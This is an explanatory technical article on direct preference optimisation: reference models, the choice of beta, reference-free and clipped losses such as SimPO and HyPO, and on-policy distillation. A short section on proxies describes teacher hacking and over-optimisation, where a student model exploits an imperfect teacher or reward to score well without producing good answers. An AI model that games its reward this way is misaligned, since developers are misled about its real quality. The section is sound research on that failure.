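# Reference models in direct preference optimisation and how students exploit their teachers in distillation

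## Background: rewards computed from model probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and on-policy distillation are methods for further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use DPO to bring a model's answers closer to the ones people prefer, and distillation to pass the abilities of one model, the teacher, to another, the student. Both methods compute the training signal from the probabilities that language models assign to text. DPO compares the model in training with a fixed reference model, usually the version from which training started, while distillation compares the student with the teacher. Much of their appeal is that neither needs a separately trained model to grade answers.

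Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and on-policy distillation are both widely used. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a book on learning from human feedback, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models since trained with DPO or a variant. DeepSeek and Kimi use on-policy distillation in their training pipelines, according to *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

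### Probabilities of tokens and answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens generated so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Sampling one token, appending it and repeating the process produces an answer y, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

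The letter π stands for "policy", the term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

These products shrink quickly, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.09 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Log-probabilities are never positive, and an answer of a few hundred tokens can easily have a log-probability of −100 or lower. If the log-probabilities of two texts differ by 1, one text is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other.

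The simplest way to shape a model's answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example answers and adjust the model to make them more probable, with −log π(y | x) as the loss for each example. The resulting SFT model is the usual starting point for DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is also the usual reference model.

### From preferences to rewards

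Writing a good answer takes more skill than choosing the better of two. Much training data therefore consists of preference pairs: a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. To learn from such pairs, a developer needs some account of how choices relate to quality. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a score r(x, y), the reward, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

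P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When the gap between the two rewards is 0, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities because they depend only on the gap, a property that DPO relies on.

Before DPO, developers usually used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer first fits a reward model, a network that outputs r(x, y), to the preference pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy whose answers score well. This requires several models and a lot of sampling during training, and is often unstable.

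### Deriving DPO

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

Here E is an average over prompts from the dataset and answers sampled from π, and πref is the reference model. The KL divergence KL(P ‖ Q) measures how far the distribution P is from Q. It is the average of log P(y) − log Q(y) over samples y drawn from P, and is zero only when P and Q are identical. The coefficient β controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

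The KL term is itself an average over answers from π, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by −β then turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E[ log π(y | x) − log πref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β ]

Now define a new distribution, π⋆:

π⋆(y | x) = πref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The normalising term Z(x) is the sum of πref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. If we take the logarithm of the definition of π⋆ and substitute it into the expression above, we get KL(π ‖ π⋆) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Z(x) does not depend on π, so this is smallest when the KL divergence is zero, which means π equals π⋆. The optimal policy is therefore the reference reweighted by exp(r(x, y)/β).

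A smaller β lets the optimal policy move further from the reference. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.40 with β = 1, 0.65 with β = 0.5, and more than 0.999 with β = 0.1. If the reference gives an answer zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the answer's reward.

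This formula is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over every possible answer to obtain Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards instead, asking which reward would make a given policy optimal. Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π⋆(y | x) / πref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The troublesome term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a preference pair have the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so β · log Z(x) appears in both and cancels. What remains is a probability of human choice written entirely in terms of two language models. Replacing π⋆ with the policy in training, πθ (θ stands for its adjustable parameters), and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss for one pair:

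loss = −log σ( β · log( πθ(y⁺ | x) / πref(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( πθ(y⁻ | x) / πref(y⁻ | x) ) )

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. The implicit reward is β · log(πθ(y | x) / πref(y | x)). It is positive when the policy gives an answer more probability than the reference does, and negative when it gives less.

Dropping Z(x) loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every family of reward functions related in this way contains exactly one reward of the implicit form, provided the reference gives every answer nonzero probability. Because the dropped term depends on the prompt, implicit rewards can be compared only between answers to the same prompt. An answer with an implicit reward of 2 on one question is not necessarily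 better than an answer with an implicit reward of 1 on another.

The equivalence with RLHF is exact only if the policy can represent any distribution and people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A real network fitted to a finite set of preference pairs only approximates the optimum.

### One pair in numbers

The loss depends on four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model. The example below uses invented log-probabilities and β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code.

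| | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference | Policy minus reference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −49 | −52 | +3 | +0.3 |
| Rejected answer | −54 | −50 | −4 | −0.4 |

The gap between the implicit rewards is 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7. Since σ(0.7) = 0.668, the two models together imply a 67% chance that a person would choose the preferred answer, and the loss is −log 0.668 = 0.40. When training begins, the policy is normally identical to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69, for every pair.

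We can do the same calculation by subtracting within each model first. The policy margin Δθ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one under the policy, here −49 + 54 = 5. The reference margin Δref is the same difference under the reference, −52 + 50 = −2, so the reference favours the rejected answer. The loss becomes −log σ(β(Δθ − Δref)), and with β = 0.1 the argument of σ is again 0.1 × (5 + 2) = 0.7.

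With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same four numbers give a gap of 3.5 and a loss of only 0.03, so moving further from the reference would barely reduce the loss. With β = 0.1, the difference between the margins would have to grow from 7 to 35 before the loss fell that low. A small β therefore permits, and even encourages, a much larger departure from the reference.

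The reference model does not change during standard DPO, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and store them. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use.

### Distillation and the two directions of KL divergence

In distillation, the training signal comes from a teacher, often a larger and more capable model that costs more to run. If only the teacher's text is available, the developer can use SFT to train the student on the teacher's answers. If the teacher's probabilities are also available, the student can learn to match the whole next-token distribution at each position, including the probabilities of tokens that did not appear.

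Matching requires a measure of mismatch, and KL divergence offers two. Forward KL, KL(πT ‖ πθ), averages over the teacher's distribution πT. Reverse KL, KL(πθ ‖ πT), averages over the student's. A perfect copy of the teacher brings both to zero, but small students cannot usually copy a large teacher perfectly, and then the choice matters. Consider a position with three candidate tokens, where A and B are both sensible and C is nonsense, and compare two imperfect students:

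| | Teacher | Student that spreads its probability | Student that concentrates on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.495 | 0.333 | 0.98 |
| Token B | 0.495 | 0.333 | 0.01 |
| Token C | 0.01 | 0.333 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Forward KL heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to outputs the teacher often produces. Here it gives a lower loss to the spread-out student, even though that student generates nonsense a third of the time. Reverse KL penalises probability placed where the teacher has almost none, so it gives a lower loss to the student that ignores B. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued for reverse KL in *MiniLLM* on the grounds that a small student trained to cover everything a large teacher might generate ends up producing text the teacher almost never would. However, reverse KL makes the student's output less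 varied. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) concluded in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* that the best choice depends on the task.

### Training on the student's own answers

A separate choice is which text to compare the student and teacher on. Using a fixed set of answers, typically ones the teacher generated beforehand, takes less compute. SFT on such answers minimises forward KL from the teacher, up to a constant. However, the student then trains only on openings the teacher would produce. In use, the student continues its own text, and one early mistake can lead it to a point that no training example covered, where further mistakes are more likely. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite a worst-case result from imitation learning that a small error ε on the expert's examples can grow into a total error of order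 εT² over T steps, so doubling the length can quadruple the total error.

On-policy distillation uses answers sampled from the current student, called rollouts, instead of fixed answers. Each token in a rollout is scored using the teacher's probabilities. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to a chess teacher grading each of a pupil's own moves. It likens training on fixed answers to watching a grandmaster play from positions the pupil would rarely reach, and ordinary reinforcement learning to playing without a teacher and learning only who won.

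Agarwal and colleagues treated the source of the text and the direction of KL as independent choices, but the common form of on-policy distillation combines student rollouts with reverse KL. Written out, it maximises

E[ log πT(y | x) − log πθ(y | x) ], with y sampled from the student

Cui and colleagues interpret this as reinforcement learning in which the teacher's log-probability is the reward, while the student's own term favours keeping the distribution spread out. The difference for a single token, given everything before it, is the teacher advantage:

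Aₜ = log πT(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log πθ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Training weights the update for each token by this number, the advantage. If the teacher gives the sampled token a probability of 0.40 and the student gives it 0.10, the advantage is log 4 = +1.39 and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02 and the student 0.30, the advantage is −2.71 and the update makes it less likely. At any point in the text, the average advantage over the student's choices is minus the reverse KL, so it is never positive. Much of the training consists of making tokens less likely by different amounts. Song and Zheng point out that a negative advantage also does not indicate which token should have come instead.

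Most implementations score each token only by its own advantage and ignore its effect on later tokens. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the full gradient would also credit each token with the advantages of all later tokens. It also shows that adding a reference model to the objective gives the teacher's reward the same form as DPO's implicit reward. Thinking Machines give an example of the odd effects of scoring each token separately, in which a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning received large penalties, but the wrong final answer received almost none because it followed predictably from the text before it.

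### A proxy for quality

A high score in either method is evidence of a good answer only to the extent that the models used to compute it are sound. DPO's implicit reward depends on a limited set of human choices, a simplified theory of how people choose, and a comparison with an imperfect reference model. In distillation the score comes from a teacher, which Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, describe as an imperfect proxy for the true distribution of good answers. They call it teacher hacking when a student exploits the teacher's imperfections. Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable", but only in the sense that a low value always means behaviour the teacher rates as probable, and a teacher can assign high probability to bad text. Both methods are subject to Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target can stop being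 a good measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this law to learned reward models, where hard optimisation can produce answers that score well but that people do not like. Over-optimisation means training past the point where true quality starts to fall while the proxy keeps improving. This can happen even without a separate reward model, because training still maximises a reward computed from the probabilities of imperfect models.

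## How the reference model weights each preference pair

In the DPO loss, −log σ(β(Δθ − Δref)), the reference model contributes one fixed number per preference pair, its margin Δref. This margin affects training through the gradient of the loss, which determines how a training step changes the policy's parameters.

Write z = β(Δθ − Δref). The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z), and z rises by β for every unit that Δθ rises. Only Δθ depends on the parameters θ, so the gradient for one pair is

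∇θ loss = −β · σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)) · [ ∇θ log πθ(y⁺ | x) − ∇θ log πθ(y⁻ | x) ]

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The reference model does not appear in the bracket. It affects only the weight in front:

w = σ(−β(Δθ − Δref))

The weight equals the probability that the two models together assign to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 for every pair before the first update, and 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 for the pair worked through in the background section. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output can degenerate without this weight, when well-learned pairs count as much as badly learned ones.

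The weight on a pair stays above 0.5 until the policy's margin, Δθ, exceeds the reference margin, Δref, and then falls towards zero. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) describes the reference margin as a separate target margin for each pair.

The policy's margin is compared with the reference's margin, Δref, which is positive when the reference ranks the pair correctly. Suppose β = 1 and Δref = +3, and the policy's margin has slipped to +1. The policy still ranks the pair correctly, but the weight is σ(2) = 0.88, so training pushes hard to restore the lost margin. If the reference ranks the pair wrongly, Δref is negative, and the policy's margin can exceed it while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

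### Premature satisfaction

When Δref = −3, the reference makes the rejected answer about 20 times as likely as the preferred one. If training raises Δθ to −1, that ratio falls to about 2.7, so the policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. With β = 1, the weight is then σ(−(−1 + 3)) = σ(−2) = 0.12, less than a quarter of its starting value.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction, because the training signal fades once the policy favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference does, even if the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. They consider this a fault because the policy generates text from its own probabilities alone, without the reference model.

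The size of the effect depends heavily on β. With the same two margins, the weight is 0.45 at β = 0.1 and 0.495 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, a common setting, the weight falls to 0.12 only when the policy margin exceeds the reference margin by 200. Margins can be large because they are sums over hundreds of tokens, but for a pair with Δref = −3 the problem practically disappears at β = 0.01.

There is also a case for the low weight. The optimal policy in DPO's derivation satisfies

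Δθ = Δref + ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) / β

so if the reference strongly favours the rejected answer and the reward gap is modest, the optimal policy favours the rejected answer too. In the worked case, the models imply that 88% of people would choose the preferred answer. If that is the true share, Δθ = −1 is exactly where DPO ought to settle. Premature satisfaction is therefore an objection to DPO's goal of staying near a reference that may be wrong. It does not show that DPO fails to reach that goal.

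To count the pairs at risk, Yuan and colleagues computed Δref for the whole training split of UltraFeedback, about 61,000 preference pairs. They used three versions of Llama 3 8B as the reference: the base model, an SFT model trained on the UltraChat-200k conversations, and the same SFT model after preference training with SimPO (described below). Stronger references ranked fewer pairs wrongly, but even the strongest, the SimPO-trained model, got about 45% wrong.

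Some of those errors probably reflect length. The count uses total log-probabilities, which fall with every extra token, so a long preferred answer can score lower than a short rejected one regardless of quality. SimPO trains the average log-probability per token, so its model was not optimised for the total. But the DPO loss uses these totals, so the weight shrinks whatever caused the error.

A better reference model, such as the one Pre-DPO constructs or one that changes during training, can reduce the number of wrongly ranked pairs. But the problem remains for the pairs it still ranks wrongly unless the loss changes.

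### Dropping the reference

Setting Δref to zero for every pair gives a weight of σ(−βΔθ). In the worked case this is σ(1) = 0.73, and it stays above 0.5 until the policy ranks the pair correctly. Losses without a reference model are about as old as DPO. Liu and colleagues describe one, SLiC-HF, which gives the comparison between answers full weight until the policy margin reaches a set target, and zero weight after that.

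Removing the reference has a side effect, because subtracting its log-probabilities also corrects for length. A long answer has a low total log-probability under both models, and most of this cancels in the difference. Without the subtraction, a policy can rank a long preferred answer first only by inflating the probabilities of long texts. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) therefore divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer, |y|:

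loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log πθ(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log πθ(y⁻ | x) − γ )

The target margin γ is the same for every pair. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. These β values are not comparable with DPO's, because averages per token are far smaller than totals.

Length normalisation can reverse the policy's ranking of two answers. In the earlier example, the policy gave the preferred answer a log-probability of −49 and the rejected one −54. If the preferred answer has 50 tokens and the rejected one 60, the averages per token are −0.98 and −0.90, so the rejected answer now ranks higher. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO gives the pair a weight of σ(0.16 + 1) = 0.76, where DPO with β = 0.1 gave it 0.33. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, point out that SimPO can be treated as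 DPO with a uniform reference. A model that gives every token the same probability has the same average log-probability on every answer, so the reference term cancels when the two answers are compared.

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO's components separately on Mistral 7B. They used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own, and reported the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO 15.1%. SimPO's score fell to 16.8% without the target margin and to 11.9% without length normalisation, when its output also became long and repetitive. Deleting the reference model alone therefore gave worse results than DPO, and SimPO's gain came from the length normalisation and target margin that replaced it.

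Two other objectives add a likelihood term, the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation), which comes from machine translation, keeps total log-probabilities:

loss = −log σ( β · log πθ(y⁺ | x) − β · log πθ(y⁻ | x) ) − λ · log πθ(y⁺ | x)

Here λ simply weights the likelihood term. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) compares odds instead. Let p(y) be the exponential of the average log-probability per token, a kind of typical token probability. Then

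loss = −log p(y⁺) − λ · log σ( log[ p(y⁺) / (1 − p(y⁺)) ] − log[ p(y⁻) / (1 − p(y⁻)) ] )

where λ weights the comparison. According to *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024), the likelihood term takes over the reference's job by keeping the policy near the text in the dataset. It also allows ORPO to train a base model directly, with no SFT stage.

That convenience came with a lower win rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% for ORPO in its original one-stage form. Running SFT first and then training on the comparison term alone raised it to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. Starting from the SFT model but keeping the likelihood term gave only 13.4%.

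What all these losses give up is an explicit pull towards the starting model. Meng and colleagues concede that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate. They saw no such collapse with proper tuning, and credit small learning rates and varied training data. The learning rate certainly mattered when they continued training Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | MMLU, general knowledge (%) |
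|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate raised the score on chat questions by nine points but lowered the mathematics score by almost twenty. Gemma 2 9B did not show this trade-off. Adding a likelihood term to SimPO on Llama 3 raised the GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% under a different test procedure, but cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%.

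A reference model does not always prevent this kind of damage. In an earlier experiment by the same authors, Llama 3 8B Instruct's GSM8K score fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and to 50.7% with SimPO. The reference seems to help when the starting model is poorly trained. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO did better than SimPO and ORPO when the SFT stage had used only 1% to 5% of the available conversations. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found that DPO and SimPO scored about the same at their best settings, but SimPO moved further from the SFT model than a length-normalised version of DPO did.

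*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends SimPO by default, and DPO for practitioners with good, diverse data and a reference model well calibrated to their domain. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues found no consistent advantage over DPO once they had tuned every method.

### Clipping the reference margin

HyPO (Hybrid-DPO), the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, keeps the reference for pairs it ranks correctly and ignores it for the others. It replaces Δref with max(0, Δref):

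loss = −log σ( β(Δθ − max(0, Δref)) )

In the worked pair, the reference margin changes from −3 to 0, so the weight becomes σ(−(−1 − 0)) = σ(1) = 0.73, about six times the DPO weight. The table compares the three rules at β = 1. The loss without a reference uses plain log-probabilities and no target margin.

| Reference margin | Policy margin | DPO | No reference | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
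| −3 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| −3 | +1 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| +3 | +3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| +3 | +1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

In the last row, the policy has lost part of a correct margin that the reference had. HyPO keeps DPO's large gradient towards restoring that margin, whereas a loss without a reference gives only a very small one.

Clipping breaks the link to RLHF. For any reference model, swapping the two answers turns a margin of −3 into +3. HyPO clips the −3 to 0, so if two annotators disagree about this pair, it uses 0 for one record and +3 for the other. No single reference distribution yields both values, so the derivation of DPO's optimal policy no longer applies.

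In the cleanest test of clipping, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and with HyPO. Both runs started from the same SFT model, used it as the reference, and followed a published DPO recipe with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. HyPO raised the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.8%, against 24.3% for DPO and 26.1% for DPO with an added likelihood term. In direct comparison, the judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time. Training time differed by about 1%.

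The main benchmark results use a stronger version of HyPO. This version uses a reference model of the same family already trained with SimPO, and subtracts another constant, h = 10, from the policy margin of every pair. Arena-Hard, the second benchmark in the table, has 500 technical questions and compares answers with those of an older GPT-4.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%): DPO / SimPO / HyPO | Arena-Hard (%): DPO / SimPO / HyPO |
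|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | 22.6 / 27.3 / 32.8 | 7.9 / 11.2 / 13.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1 / 38.4 / 38.9 | 15.4 / 20.5 / 25.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, after SFT | 24.3 / 30.7 / 34.7 | 23.0 / 30.1 / 33.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9 / 46.0 / 49.5 | 31.5 / 32.1 / 35.2 |

HyPO also beat DPO on Qwen 2.5 7B (38.0% against 27.9% on AlpacaEval 2), on the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo (55.7% against 50.4%), and with a different preference dataset, HelpSteer2. These are all small models, and an AI judge decided which answer was better in every case.

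In ablations on the two Llama 3 models, Yuan and colleagues averaged the length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2. By this measure, the full method was 8.9 points ahead of DPO. Removing the constant h reduced that lead by 1.5 points, going back to the ordinary reference reduced it by 4.1, and doing both reduced it by 4.2. Clipping alone therefore accounts for 4.7 of the 8.9 points, and most of the rest depends on first training another model with SimPO. The results barely changed when they moved the clipping threshold slightly away from zero or replaced the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve.

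Wrong labels are a more serious limitation, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Sometimes the reference ranks a pair correctly and the label is wrong. DPO then reduces the pair's weight as training proceeds, while HyPO keeps pushing the policy towards the worse answer. By design, HyPO behaves like DPO on pairs where the reference's ranking matches the label.

Yuan and colleagues state that HyPO maintains or improves performance on all the other tasks they tested, but their GSM8K scores do not support this. HyPO scored below the starting model in all four settings, and below DPO on the two Llama 3 models (49.7% against 54.7%, and 70.3% against 73.5%).

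### How much the baseline matters

Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. This is the mean of twelve relative gains, three win rates for each of four starting models, which range from 10.8% to 75.9%. The largest gain comes from the lowest baseline, Mistral's 7.9% on Arena-Hard, where an extra six points is a 76% improvement. The average absolute gain is about nine points.

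The comparison also sets the full version of HyPO against DPO with an ordinary SFT or instruction-tuned reference. In the clean test on Llama 3 8B, clipping alone raised the length-controlled win rate by 19% and the raw win rate by 30%, in relative terms. The full method raised them by 43% and 53% on the same model.

DPO's results also depend on how it is tuned. Yuan and colleagues tried two values of β for DPO, 0.01 and 0.1, and chose settings by validation loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues, again with UltraChat and UltraFeedback, tried six values from 0.001 to 0.1 and judged them by benchmark results. DPO did best at β = 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.005 on Mistral 7B, both lower than either value Yuan and colleagues tried. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests on the Llama models, DPO also got steadily worse as the learning rate fell from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, the rate used in the clean test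 of HyPO.

A smaller β also weakens premature satisfaction in DPO itself. On a pair the reference ranks wrongly, the arguments of σ in DPO and HyPO differ by β · |Δref|. For Δref = −50, the difference is 0.5 at β = 0.01 and 0.15 at β = 0.003. Well-tuned DPO may therefore already have part of HyPO's benefit. However, HyPO might also improve with a smaller β, since it was tuned with the same two-value search.

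DPO scores vary a lot between papers, even when the models, preference data, benchmark and judge are nominally the same. For Llama 3 8B after SFT, Meng and colleagues obtained a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% with DPO, while Yuan and colleagues obtained 24.3%. HyPO's relative gain on that model would be 91% instead of 43% if measured against the lower figure. SimPO's score also rose between the two papers, from 22.0% to 30.7%, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

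It is unknown how much the 41.2% average gain would shrink if DPO were better tuned, but it is sensitive to DPO's scores. If every DPO score were 10% higher in relative terms and HyPO's scores stayed the same, the gain would fall to 28%. If DPO's scores were 20% higher, the gain would fall to 18%.

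## Choosing the reference model and how strongly to hold to it

Before a DPO run, the developer has to choose a reference model and a value of β. The usual reference is the SFT model, and early recipes commonly set β to 0.1. Later experiments suggest that 0.1 is often too high, and that a different reference model sometimes helps and sometimes does harm.

The two choices depend on each other. The optimal policy's margin equals the reference margin plus the reward gap divided by β. If the reference ranks a pair wrongly, the optimal policy therefore ranks it correctly only when

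β < ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) / |Δref|

Suppose Δref = −50 and the reward gap is 1, so that 73% of people would choose the preferred answer. Then β must be below 0.02 for the optimal policy to rank the pair correctly. At β = 0.1, the gap would have to exceed 5, which means more than 99% agreement. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this inequality in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* and treat it as a condition for DPO to be equivalent to RLHF. That seems too strong because, as they acknowledge, the RLHF optimum also ranks the pair wrongly when the inequality fails. But the inequality shows why a poor reference needs a small β.

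### How small β should be

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024; Findings of NAACL 2025) is the most direct test of both choices. Liu, Liu and Cohan trained two SFT models with 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback for three epochs and kept the checkpoint of each with the lowest validation loss. One model was built on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2 7B, on Llama 2. In the first experiment, each model was its own reference. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward and the policy itself each ranked correctly.

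| β | Mistral: win rate (%) | Mistral: reward / policy ranking (%) | Tulu 2: win rate (%) | Tulu 2: reward / policy ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 50.0 / 43.5 | 8.50 | 50.0 / 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8 / 49.5 | 9.38 | 77.3 / 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4 / 51.3 | 9.96 | 77.8 / 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6 / 54.4 | 10.46 | 76.6 / 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1 / 60.5 | 7.86 | 75.8 / 60.5 |
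| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6 / 70.4 | degenerate | 75.0 / 68.0 |

The best values of β are five to ten times smaller than 0.1, and the win rate drops sharply just below them. Halving β from its best value lowered the Mistral model's win rate by almost four points. The same change put Tulu 2 below its score before DPO, and halving β again made its output degenerate. A smaller model, Qwen2 1.5B, did best at β = 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001. With about 800 test questions, sampling error alone is roughly one point, so the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 on Mistral is not meaningful.

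The ranking figures help to explain why a β of 0.1 is too high. At that value, Mistral's implicit reward ranks 72% of pairs correctly, but the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability in only 49.5% of pairs. As with premature satisfaction, the policy has moved in the right direction on most pairs without reversing the reference's mistakes. Lowering β lets it reverse more of them. However, the policy trained at β = 0.005 ranked the most pairs correctly but wrote the worst answers of the five Mistral runs, so ranking accuracy alone is not enough to choose β.

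Liu and colleagues then found that DPO lowered the probability of most tokens a little and of a few tokens enormously. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-sequence token, which stops the answer, had the largest drop in probability. The drop grew as β shrank, so smaller values of β generally produced longer answers. A fall of 10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. The KL penalty applies to whole answers and does little to prevent such extreme changes in single tokens, which may partly explain why performance collapses so suddenly.

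Removing the reference made the length problem worse. With the plain loss −log σ(βΔθ), which has neither length normalisation nor a target margin, Mistral's best win rate was 12.84%, compared with 16.25% with DPO. Its answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 with DPO and 205 before training. The plain loss worked best at β = 100, where the training signal almost vanishes once the policy's margin is slightly positive. A third loss, which used the SFT model's probability of the answer without the prompt as the reference, reached a win rate of 13.63%.

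Liu and colleagues point out that the choice of β can determine which method looks better. ORPO scored 14.7% in a comparable setting, beating the published DPO model trained at β = 0.1 (13.42%) but losing to DPO at β = 0.01. They did not train a SimPO model, so their result does not show that using a reference model is better than SimPO's length normalisation with a target margin.

### Whether a good β carries over

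Two later papers report larger searches. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, tuned β and then the learning rate for four starting models. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, varied both together on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and chose the setting with the best average over eleven benchmarks. In every row below, the reference is the SFT or instruction-tuned starting model. Dolci is the preference dataset of the Olmo 3 models.

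| Source | Starting model | Preference data | β values tried | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mistral 7B, after SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.005 to 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues | Tulu 2 7B | UltraFeedback | 0.005 to 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, after SFT | UltraFeedback | 0.005 to 1 | 0.005 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | The model's own answers | 0.005 to 1 | 0.05 |
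| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | The model's own answers | 0.005 to 1 | 0.01 |
| Mahadik and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B to 14B | UltraFeedback | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Mahadik and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Dolci | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.01 |

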